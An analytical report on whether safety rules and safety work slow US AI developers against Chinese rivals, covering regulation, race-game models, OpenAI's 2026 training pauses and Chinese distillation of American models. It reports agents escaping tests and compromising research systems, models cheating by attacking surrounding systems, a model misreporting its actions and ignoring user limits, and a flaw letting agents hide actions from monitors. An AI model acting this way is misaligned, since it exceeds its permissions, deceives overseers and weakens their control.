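China's rules on catastrophic risks are weaker than its rules on content. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to monitoring AI risks but sets no detailed tests for frontier developers. The state standards body's safety framework of September 2026 is only guidance, and China has no equivalent of SB 53's requirement that large developers publish a plan for catastrophic risks and follow it.

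### What each country requires before release

The main differences in late 2026 are:

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before public release | Publish a risk report under California law; federal testing is voluntary | Assess risks, test the model, prepare documents and notify the Commission | Complete a security assessment and register with the regulator |
| Routine power to hold up a release | None | None, but the Commission can later restrict or withdraw a model | The regulator can withhold registration |
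| Main subject of the tests | Weapons, hacking and loss of control | Similar, with wider risks to society | Politics, discrimination, privacy and commercial violations |
| Research and internal use | Large developers report catastrophic risks | Largely exempt before a model reaches the market | Exempt from the generative AI measures |

Differences in enforcement matter as much as differences in rules. An American state usually has to prove a violation in court after it has happened. On 16 November 2026, four months after the attack on Hugging Face, California sued OpenAI over it. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the attack, because the law counts a loss of control as a critical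 incident only if it causes death or injury, though other parts of its definition could apply. Companies that comply with the frontier AI laws may therefore still face penalties under other laws.

Chinese regulators can act much faster than American ones and with less explanation. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign, the Cyberspace Administration of China took action against more than 3,500 AI products. Chinese developers can't count on a court to overrule the regulator. But the government can speed up an application or overlook a violation when a company is important to national policy. The burden may therefore be lighter than the written rules suggest for favoured companies such as DeepSeek, and heavier for start-ups without connections.

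Chinese developers face more control than American ones when they launch a product for the public, but less legal pressure to test for catastrophic risks. Neither country requires developers to get permission to train a frontier model. If Chinese developers do work faster because they take less care, the cause is more likely to be what companies in each country choose to do than what the law requires.

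### Data that would settle the question

Developers could answer most of this question by publishing dates. For each model, they would report when training ended, when staff began using it, when each test started and finished, and when the company released it. They would also record which tests they ran only because of a law, and whether the next training run had to wait. Outside auditors could check these records without publishing trade secrets.

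The New York and Illinois laws will allow a limited test starting in January 2027. Researchers could compare the time between training and release before and after that date, and check whether Illinois's audits lengthen it. Because there are only a few frontier developers and models change rapidly, they could detect a delay of months but probably not one of days. They could also use the French method to look for developers that stop just short of 10^26 calculations or $500 million in revenue. A cluster just below either limit would be strong evidence that the rules discourage growth.

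The most useful figure for China would be the time from application to registration for each service, including applications that companies withdrew. The CAC publishes lists of successful applicants, but they don't show how long the others waited. If a typical updated model clears the process in a few days, Chinese rules do little to slow even public launches. If it takes two or three months, Chinese developers already face the kind of delay that Trump considered too long when his advisers proposed it for American developers.

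## Whether skipping safety work makes a developer faster

Even where the law requires little, a developer might gain time by taking less care than its rivals. Most formal models of races between developers assume that skipping safety work makes a developer faster. OpenAI's troubles in 2026 provide some real-world evidence on whether it does.

### A model of the race

Many later models build on the one that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, set out. Several teams race to build a transformative AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is

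c − s

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. With probability s, the winner's AI works as intended. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.3 and its rival has 1.0. If the rival takes no precautions, it scores 1.0, so the leader wins as long as the safety level subtracted from its own capability is less than its lead of 0.3. At a safety level of 0.29, the leader wins but has a 71% chance of causing a disaster. At 0.4, it loses to a rival whose AI is certain to cause one. The leader would need a lead of more than 1 to take every precaution and still win.

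But a rival may not want to win by skipping safety work. In the model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses safety s, and its lead is Δ. To overtake, the rival must cut its own safety to about s − Δ, so winning is worth s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The rival has no reason to overtake as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which means that

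s ≤ Δ / e

A leader 0.3 ahead can maintain a safety level of 0.3 at full enmity (e = 1) and 0.6 at half enmity, so halving enmity cuts the chance of disaster from 70% to 40%. A politician who thinks Chinese dominance would be as bad as a catastrophe is in effect setting e to 1.

The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2:

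| What teams know about capabilities | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about their own | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% | 45% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity between them make a disaster more likely. So does knowing rivals' capabilities, because a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut safety to stay ahead. One exception is that adding teams lowers the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than safety for winning. Only weak teams cut safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

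The model supports Amodei's view that a larger lead leaves more room for caution. It also suggests that precise measurements of the gap between American and Chinese AI systems could encourage risk-taking. But in this model, each unit of safety always reduces speed by one unit, and a careless team never suffers a setback before the finish.

### Later models that change the result

*To regulate or not* (2019) models the race as a series of rounds. Teams sell products along the way and divide the market according to their speed, but a team that skips safety may be found out and earn nothing. Speed is the better strategy in a short race, where the final prize matters most, but in a long race teams have more income to lose if they are caught. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) assumes that the chance of a setback or disaster grows each time the winner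 skips precautions.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game of this kind to compare people with language models, which tended towards more extreme strategies. A careful company advances one step per round. A careless one advances 1.5 steps but builds up a risk of a setback. If setbacks cost time, the careless company stays ahead only while it loses less than a third of its time to them, since 1.5 × 2/3 = 1. In general, if skipping safety makes a developer faster by a fraction g, the advantage disappears once setbacks take up this share of its time:

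g / (1 + g)

Other models change what the players want. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each competitor promises to share its profits if it wins, which should make losing less painful and so reduce enmity.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that each choose between racing and a moratorium. A country gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − W for losing safely, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. The paper sets the safety level of a racing country at 0.85. In a simplified version, the countries are evenly matched, a disaster is worth 0 to both, and a country that races alone always wins. Racing alone is then worth 0.85. If both pause, each can expect 1 − W/2, which is better than 0.85 if W is below 0.3. If racing carried a 50% chance of disaster instead of 15%, pausing together would be better for any W below 1. Self-interest can therefore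 be enough for a moratorium if both countries believe the danger is high enough.

Two papers are more pessimistic. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "Saviour's Trap", in which a player that thinks it would build AI more safely than its rival has an extra reason to go first. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each side cares about its capability relative to the other's, so neither is willing to pause alone and both cut alignment work to the minimum. That result holds only if alignment work slows the growth of capability. If alignment work sometimes speeds up that growth, a developer that wants to win has a reason to do at least some of it.

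### What safety work costs

OpenAI has published one of the few estimates of how much compute safety work uses. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company expanded its monitoring of models during training and testing. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% of the compute used to run the models being monitored. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to stop the work unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

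That is far more than the 1 or 2% that Alexander allowed for safety rules. If a tenfold compute advantage is worth one to two years, a developer whose whole compute bill rose by 20% would lose about one to two months. The real loss should be smaller, because OpenAI monitors only some of its work.

Safety work also takes engineers' time. OpenAI had to move its research into more isolated computing environments, which it said caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also warned that the safeguards on its GPT-6 Astra model would sometimes slow or stop customers' legitimate work, including defending against hackers.

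Developers have also held back finished models. OpenAI postponed GPT-5.6 for weeks after the US government raised cybersecurity concerns, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026).

### What OpenAI's setbacks cost in time

OpenAI lost time in 2026 because its models did things they were not supposed to do:

| Problem | What OpenAI stopped | Length |
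|---|---|---|
| Agents broke out of a test and compromised OpenAI's own research systems (July) | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| The same incident, and signs that Astra was dangerously good at hacking | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| A research model gained limited internet access (September) | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |
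| GPT-6.1 Astra failed internal safety standards (September) | The model's release, planned for October | Cancelled; the next version came out on 17 November |

OpenAI's September pause in frontier model training lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found several ways out, which OpenAI then closed.

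The July and September pauses add up to 25 days, or about 7% of a year. By the formula for setbacks, skipping precautions would have had to make OpenAI about 7% faster all year to make up for the pauses.

That calculation probably overstates the loss, because OpenAI kept most of its chips busy. When it restricted work on Astra in August, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week. But researchers moved other projects onto the freed chips, which offset about 85% of the fall, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Those figures imply that total use fell by about 2% in the work OpenAI analysed. A pause on one model may therefore slow a company much less than stopping all research for the same number of days.

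Cancelling the release also caused only a modest delay. Customers got GPT-6.2 Astra two to seven weeks after they would have got GPT-6.1, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 was due. GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

It is debatable whether carelessness or caution caused these delays. Parrack counts the pauses as setbacks that better precautions might have prevented. But OpenAI chose to pause, and someone who fears a reckless Chinese rival could reply that such a rival would have kept training.

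But ignoring the problem would have had drawbacks too. Agents that break into a company's research systems can damage its experiments. If they also tamper with the program that grades them, researchers can no longer tell whether a model has improved. These drawbacks affect a developer whether or not it worries about anyone else's safety, though nobody has measured how large they are.

### Safety work that improves the product

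In *AI arms race*, a 2017 online discussion of Armstrong and colleagues' paper, a commenter objected to the paper's model on the grounds that developers need some kinds of safety to build anything useful. The reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra support this objection. Astra did not reliably stay within the limits users had set or accurately report what it had done, according to Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. Both problems would matter to a business that gives an AI agent access to its files.

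OpenAI has reported several cases in which alignment work came with better performance or cost little:

- For GPT-5, it replaced training that made the model either answer or refuse with training to give the most helpful answer that was still safe. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* reports gains in both safety and helpfulness.
- Mixing a small share of training on traits such as truthfulness into the usual reinforcement learning improved a model on 44 of 53 tests of honesty, cheating, health advice and similar matters, according to gentic.news.
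- GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's most capable released model in September and, by its own tests, its best aligned. Given very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of tests. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks honestly.

OpenAI chose and ran most of these tests, and it benefits from showing that its models are safe and useful. Astra had also improved in many other ways, so its results don't show that alignment work made it more capable.

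Only some safety work also improves the product. Customers will pay for a model that follows instructions, but few will pay more because its developer tested whether it could help make a biological weapon. A developer in a hurry will probably keep the work that improves its product and cut the tests for rare disasters. This could save some time, but probably not much if Alexander is right about how little such tests cost.

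### Whether Chinese developers take less care

Chinese developers publish very little about safety testing. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found safety results for 31 (3.6%), and only nine had results by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). This is strong evidence of poor disclosure but weaker evidence of poor testing, because the companies may have run tests privately and, at an average of 95 models per company, most of the models can't have been flagships.

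Kimi K3 attempted attacks when UK AISI and CAISI asked it to, which is more direct evidence, though their tests don't show how much better American safeguards would have worked. American safeguards also let some requests through. In OpenAI's own test of attempts to get around its hacking restrictions, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%.

Moonshot also had less to gain from strong safeguards, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing. Skipping them may have saved Moonshot some work, but that probably explains little of Kimi K3's progress.

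ChinaTalk reports that Chinese companies tend to rush models out, while OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best ones in-house for months. It therefore adds two months to the seven-month gap that Epoch AI measured from release dates. Releasing a model sooner makes a company look closer to the frontier, but it doesn't help its researchers build the next model faster.

Independent safety ratings put some Chinese developers ahead of some American ones. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against AI risks, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on matters such as risk assessment and safety plans. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba ranked above America's xAI but below Meta. xAI, China's DeepSeek and Europe's Mistral all received failing grades, and the panel called inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional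 one".

The best grades still went to American companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic received a C+ and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. No company received an A in any category, and all nine failed on preparing for existential dangers. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* notes that the panel used public data and a survey that xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not return. A company that tests carefully but discloses little would therefore get a low grade.

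Leading Chinese companies also have less developed plans for handling dangerous models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found major gaps in the safety plans of Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, but also in those of Meta and xAI. Z.ai had said it was working on a plan for existential risks.

### Differences among American developers

A company may not follow its written plan. The July panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. That month, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly put in place the protections its policy required for using a powerful model widely inside the company. According to AllSides (2025), OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 in 2025 without its usual safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier.

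Even the most careful companies disagreed about when to stop. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some work, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to continue (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had temporarily paused some advanced training (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

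The top three companies in the safety index are among the strongest AI developers in the world, while xAI and DeepSeek received failing grades and trail them. This comparison can't show that safety work makes companies faster, since rich companies can afford both better models and larger safety teams. But it suggests that skipping safety work is not a major source of speed.

### What nobody has measured

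No leading developer in either country has published a full account of the staff, compute and calendar time it spends on safety. OpenAI's 20% figure covers only monitoring. There is also no good estimate of how much time OpenAI would have saved by isolating its research systems before July. If the work would have taken as long earlier in the year, OpenAI gained only a few months of faster experiments by putting it off, and it would have to weigh that gain against the pauses.

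Much less is known about setbacks at Chinese companies. OpenAI reviewed its agents' past activity, learned how often they had misbehaved, and notified more than 100 organisations, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Even then, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. A company that monitors less would find fewer incidents, so a clean public record at a Chinese developer would be weak evidence that it had few incidents.

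Outside testing could show how well companies' models behave. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. But to find out whether safety work slows development, evaluators would also need access to the companies' internal research. They could compare how many useful experiments similar projects complete with more and less monitoring, excluding experiments that had to be repeated because a model cheated or broke something.

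## What would happen to the gap if American labs slowed down

An American slowdown would also slow Chinese developers, because they learn a lot from American models and would have less to learn from if those models stopped improving. Many people who expect China to overtake during a slowdown assume that Chinese developers would keep going at their present speed, which they might if they made all their progress alone. How much they would slow depends on how much they copy, and on whether American developers stop building better models or only wait longer to release them.

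### How distillation works

To distil a stronger model, a developer writes many prompts that call for the skill it wants, such as repairing software, and sends them to that model. The developer records the answers and any visible reasoning, throws out the bad answers, and trains its own model to produce the rest.

Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, takes far fewer resources than learning by trial and error. The Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* explains that frontier developers have no stronger model to imitate, so they have to rely on reinforcement learning. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

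Copying has limits, though. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares models that learned from DeepSeek's R1. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics contest. A copy with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Good reasoning across many kinds of task also requires large-scale reinforcement learning, so a developer that copies must still build its own training tasks and use compute to train on them.

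Distillation is often legitimate. Developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and OpenAI offers customers tools for it, according to CNAS (2026). Elon Musk told a federal court that "generally all the AI companies" do it, Thorbecke (2026) reports in *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI*. American companies object to rivals using their models to train competing ones, which Toner (2026) described in Senate testimony as a breach of the companies' terms of service.

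### How much Chinese developers copy

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. It doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese developers go through resellers that run thousands of fraudulent accounts. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, on about 24,000 accounts, to three companies. In September, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported a far larger campaign by Alibaba. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives Anthropic's new figure for DeepSeek.

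| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | When |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 | disclosed in February 2026 |
| Moonshot | more than 3.4 million | disclosed in February 2026 |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million | disclosed in February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | more than 12 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Alibaba | more than 151 million | May to July 2026 |

According to Anthropic, Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning by adding a fixed instruction to each prompt, then used the results to train three generations of its Qwen models. Alibaba also had Claude help with the company's AI research. Moonshot sent some of its customers' requests to Claude and kept the exchanges for training.

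The MiniMax campaign is good evidence that Chinese developers value new American models. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop models, as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports. They also argued that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost leaves out the true cost of the data it copied. They said only that the Chinese government was "likely"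 aware of the extraction.

A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. In July, Moonshot had told a Chinese newspaper that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, not from distillation, according to The Business Times.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's accusations against its competitors. Thorbecke also quotes Qian, who thinks it is probably an exaggeration to treat every Chinese grey-market account as part of a systematic copying campaign, since students and professors use these accounts too. Still, three American companies and three government agencies have reported the same practice, so it is hard to doubt that copying happens.

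It is much harder to say how much the copying helps. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman call the size of the benefit "unclear and disputed", because another model's outputs can interact badly with a developer's existing training. Chan told Congress that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain Chinese progress. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) wants policymakers to find out how much it contributes before adding restrictions.

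The volume of data is at least large enough to matter. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

### What else a follower saves

Besides distillation, drafting includes waiting to buy training materials until they are cheaper. American developers pay high prices for the newest training data and for reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can practise tasks. Suppliers often sell the same material more widely months later. In a hypothetical example from ChinaTalk, one of two identical laboratories waits and buys these materials for a tenth of the price. It gets the same training results and has money left over.

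A follower also learns which ideas work. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, even though DeepMind had released limited information. Researchers also spread ideas when they change jobs or gossip.

But ideas also flow from China to the United States, and when both sides learn the same technique, the compute ratio doesn't change. Epoch AI therefore thinks distillation helps followers more than the spread of ideas does, because only followers have a stronger model to copy.

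### Converting compute into months

In ChinaTalk's view, the think tank IFP has made the best estimate so far of how much distillation helps Chinese developers catch up. IFP starts from the premise that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. IFP then uses evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1 to estimate that distillation closes about 6.5 months of that gap.

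The arithmetic is simple. Sixteen is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or four doublings, so each doubling of compute is worth

13 / 4 = 3.25 months

Distillation recovers 6.5 months, which is as much as two doublings. It therefore helps Chinese developers about as much as having four times as many chips, the comparison 80,000 Hours makes. For a compute ratio R, the lead in months would be

3.25 × log2(R) − 6.5

If American developers halved their research compute, the ratio would fall from 16 to 8, and the lead would fall from 6.5 months to 3.25. If they cut it to a quarter, the lead would disappear.

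That is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that copying cuts the lead by 6.5 months however small the gap is. A developer can't surpass a model by distilling it, so copying should help less as the gap narrows. IFP's figures are equally consistent with copying closing half of whatever lead compute would otherwise produce. Halving American research compute would then reduce the compute lead from 13 months to 9.75 and the actual lead from 6.5 months to about 4.9, a loss of 1.6 months, or half the loss estimated above.

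Under this rule, the share of the lead lost depends on the starting ratio, not on the value of 3.25 months per doubling. Halving a ratio of 16 to one removes one of four doublings, and therefore a quarter of the lead. If the ratio is really five to one, as it could be when rented chips count as Chinese, halving it would remove about 43% of the lead.

### How firm the conversion is

Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, or 3.6 to 7.2 months per doubling. This is more time per doubling than IFP's conversion gives. At 7.2 months per doubling, halving research compute could erase the whole American lead if copying stayed equally useful.

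Better algorithms also let a follower with fewer chips catch up after a while, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates in which the compute needed halves every six to eight months. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that it halves every 2 to 2.9 months. These faster figures probably include some of the benefit of distillation, since a model that learned by copying another would look unusually efficient.

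These estimates are closer to IFP's than they seem, because a follower also acquires more chips over time. If the compute needed halved every eight months, a follower would make up one doubling every 3.25 months if it also multiplied its training compute by about 4.6 each year. If the compute needed halved every six months, multiplying training compute by about 3.2 each year would be enough. A Chinese developer that couldn't get chips that quickly would take longer to catch up.

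The benefit of distillation is even less certain. When Epoch AI compared models that had learned from R1 with ordinary ones, distillation appeared to reduce the pre-training compute needed by several times on a set of science questions, and by hundreds of times or more on a mathematics test. After considering broader evidence, Epoch AI weakly favoured a reduction of several times, which is consistent with IFP's fourfold figure. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times.

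IFP's remaining 6.5 months are close to the roughly seven-month gap Epoch AI has measured. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but a larger compute lead offset by more copying would also fit the measured gap. ChinaTalk suspects that all forms of drafting combined are worth slightly more than 6.5 months.

### Limits on compute or automated research

ChinaTalk considers two ways the United States might slow down. In one, rules restrict what developers put into their research, for example by limiting compute or the use of AI to automate the work. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would then lose a chunk of its lead, but probably not all of it.

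If American developers halved their research compute and then let it grow at the usual rate, they would lose 1.6 to 3.25 months of their lead, but only once. A fixed ceiling is more dangerous because the loss would recur. If American research compute stopped growing while China's doubled every year, the compute lead would shrink by another 3.25 months each year. To preserve the lead, a long-lasting limit would have to rise over time, or the United States would have to stop China from adding chips.

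The effect of a complete stop depends on how much copying narrows the gap. If American developers made no progress for six months while Chinese developers kept improving as fast as their own compute allowed, the lead would, in the usual view, shrink by six months, from 6.5 months to 0.5. If copying closes half the gap, the compute lead would fall from 13 months to 7, and the actual lead from 6.5 months to 3.5. Each month of pause would then shorten the actual lead by two weeks, and China would catch up after 13 months instead of 6.5.

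Chinese developers wouldn't slow down much at first, because they could still copy the models American labs had already released. As they approached the American level, they would run out of models to copy and have to solve new problems themselves.

Limits on using AI to automate research are harder to assess. Automated researchers run on chips, so a country with far more chips can run far more of them. Epoch AI expects this advantage to widen the gap in the next few years even if the compute ratio stays the same. American developers would give up that benefit under such limits. If Chinese developers kept automating their research, they might improve faster than they do now, and an estimate based on past progress would understate how much of their lead American developers lost. The limits would be safest while China's models were too weak, or its chips too scarce, for automation to speed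 up its research much.

### Longer delays before release

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, American labs would keep improving their models at the same pace but wait longer to release them so that they could run safety tests. This would protect the public from untested models but would do much less to protect against an accident during development.

A delay of this kind looks much better for the American lead. ChinaTalk supposes that Chinese developers gain about six months by drafting, or learning from American models. If American laboratories held their models back for six more months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

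The rule that copying closes half the gap gives a similar answer. Let L be the lead in months that compute alone would produce, and h the extra months for which American developers hold back a finished model. Chinese developers working alone would be L − h months behind the best model they could copy. If copying closes half of that distance, the American lead, counting unreleased models, is

L − (L − h) / 2 = (L + h) / 2

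The lead of the released American models is (L − h) / 2. With IFP's figures, the results in months are:

| American policy | Lead, counting unreleased models | Lead of released models |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Halve research compute | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Hold models back six months longer | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| Do both | 7.9 | 1.9 |
| Make no progress for six months | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The exact numbers mean little, but the direction of the effect is fairly robust. Even if older models were as useful to copy as newer ones, the lead inside the laboratories would stay at 6.5 months, because the delay wouldn't slow American research. Developers that wanted to restrict compute could therefore lose less ground by combining the restriction with the delay.

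The delay would set the United States back if winning means the widest use of AI. American businesses and government agencies would work with older models, and Chinese models would look closer to the best ones on sale. Theft of a model's weights would also undo the benefit of holding it back.

The early evidence from Claude Mythos Preview is less encouraging than the table. Anthropic never released the model to the public and has seen no attempts to distil it, yet Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to it at building exploits about four months after Anthropic announced it. Z.ai could still learn from other strong models, and by mid-2026 it had copied billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to the advisory. Anthropic's research suggests that distilling a model's reasoning can improve hacking skills even when the copied exchanges contain little about hacking. A delay by one company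 may therefore achieve little unless its American rivals also hold back their models.

### Whether Chinese developers would innovate more

Some people in China think copying holds Chinese companies back. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, one Chinese outlet paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude could keep narrowing the gap but would make it hard to surpass American models. Another outlet reported that he wanted to avoid angering the White House. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, warned in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" if it didn't move from imitation to originality.

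An American slowdown might push Chinese companies to build their own infrastructure, because they would have less to copy. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that some laboratories distilled Claude instead of building their own infrastructure "just to be fast". Chinese companies would also have time to catch up on skills that American developers already have.

But companies that want to innovate still need compute for experiments. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, developed modern language models and the first reasoning models. It sees little reason to expect companies with fewer chips to discover new methods faster.

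This objection is therefore weak against a delay of a few months, since a lab needs time to build infrastructure and run experiments, but much stronger against a slowdown of several years, especially if China solves its chip shortage in the meantime.

### Defences that may already have cut copying

If American companies have already stopped most distillation, Chinese developers depend less on new American models than IFP's estimate implies. Each month of American delay would then shorten the lead by closer to a full month. But the lead should also grow towards the 13 months that the American advantage in compute would produce on its own, so American developers would have more lead to give up. This growth would take time, because Chinese developers keep what they have already copied.

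Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for suspicious patterns of use. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI reports that testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Anthropic also charges for requests that Claude refuses, which makes failed attempts expensive.

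Chinese developers have found ways around earlier defences. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another. One laboratory tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract Claude's reasoning, then ran a larger campaign with the few that worked. Researchers have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Other models learned a great deal from these reconstructions.

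Coding ability is especially hard to protect from copying. A coding agent has to carry out many of its steps, such as editing files and running tests, on the customer's computer, where the customer can see and record them. A Chinese developer can run the resulting code, keep what works and train on that without seeing the hidden reasoning. In ChinaTalk's view, coding is where Chinese developers have copied most and come closest to the frontier. But DeepSeek trailed badly on CAISI's private programming test, which suggests that they haven't copied all of that ability.

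American companies could go further, but stricter defences also affect honest customers. The September advisory recommends secretly giving worse answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that wrongly suspected customers would have no way of knowing.

Early signs suggest the defences work at least partly. They contributed to the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5 and, according to The Business Times, have also slowed Moonshot. But Z.ai still released GLM-5.4 in November. It builds on an existing model with 750 billion weights, though Z.ai says it performs like one three or four times that size. If that is true, Z.ai can still make good progress with less to copy.

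### What lost revenue could cost

Delays and defences both cost American companies money they might otherwise spend on chips. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic might give up about 5 to 7% of its revenue by blocking distillers. If its research compute fell by the same percentage, it would lose seven to ten days, based on IFP's conversion. That is much less than the 6.5 months its competitors may gain from distillation, so blocking them would be worthwhile.

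Holding back every new model would probably cost more. A company that had to cut its research compute by 20% would lose about a month of progress. Investors might also pay less for companies that couldn't sell their best products promptly, and the largest developers depend on investors to fund new data centres. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose revenue but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese ones. Moonshot's struggle to serve its own customers in July supports that doubt. Customers might also keep using older American models.

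This effect depends heavily on the length of the delay. A 30-day wait would probably not change American investment much, but a permanent six-month wait could, particularly if Chinese models nearly matched the American models on sale.

### Measuring how much China depends on copying

A controlled experiment would provide the clearest evidence of how much distillation helps. A laboratory could train two models of the same size with the same compute, but include a stronger model's outputs in only one model's training data. It could then increase the other model's compute until the two performed equally well on a broad set of private tests. The extra compute would measure the benefit of distillation. Repeating the experiment with outputs from older models would show how much a release delay reduces that benefit.

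ByteDance provides a less controlled comparison. If its models keep up with those of Chinese companies that still distil, copying matters less than IFP thinks. Researchers would have to account for ByteDance's greater resources and check that its staff followed the ban on distillation.

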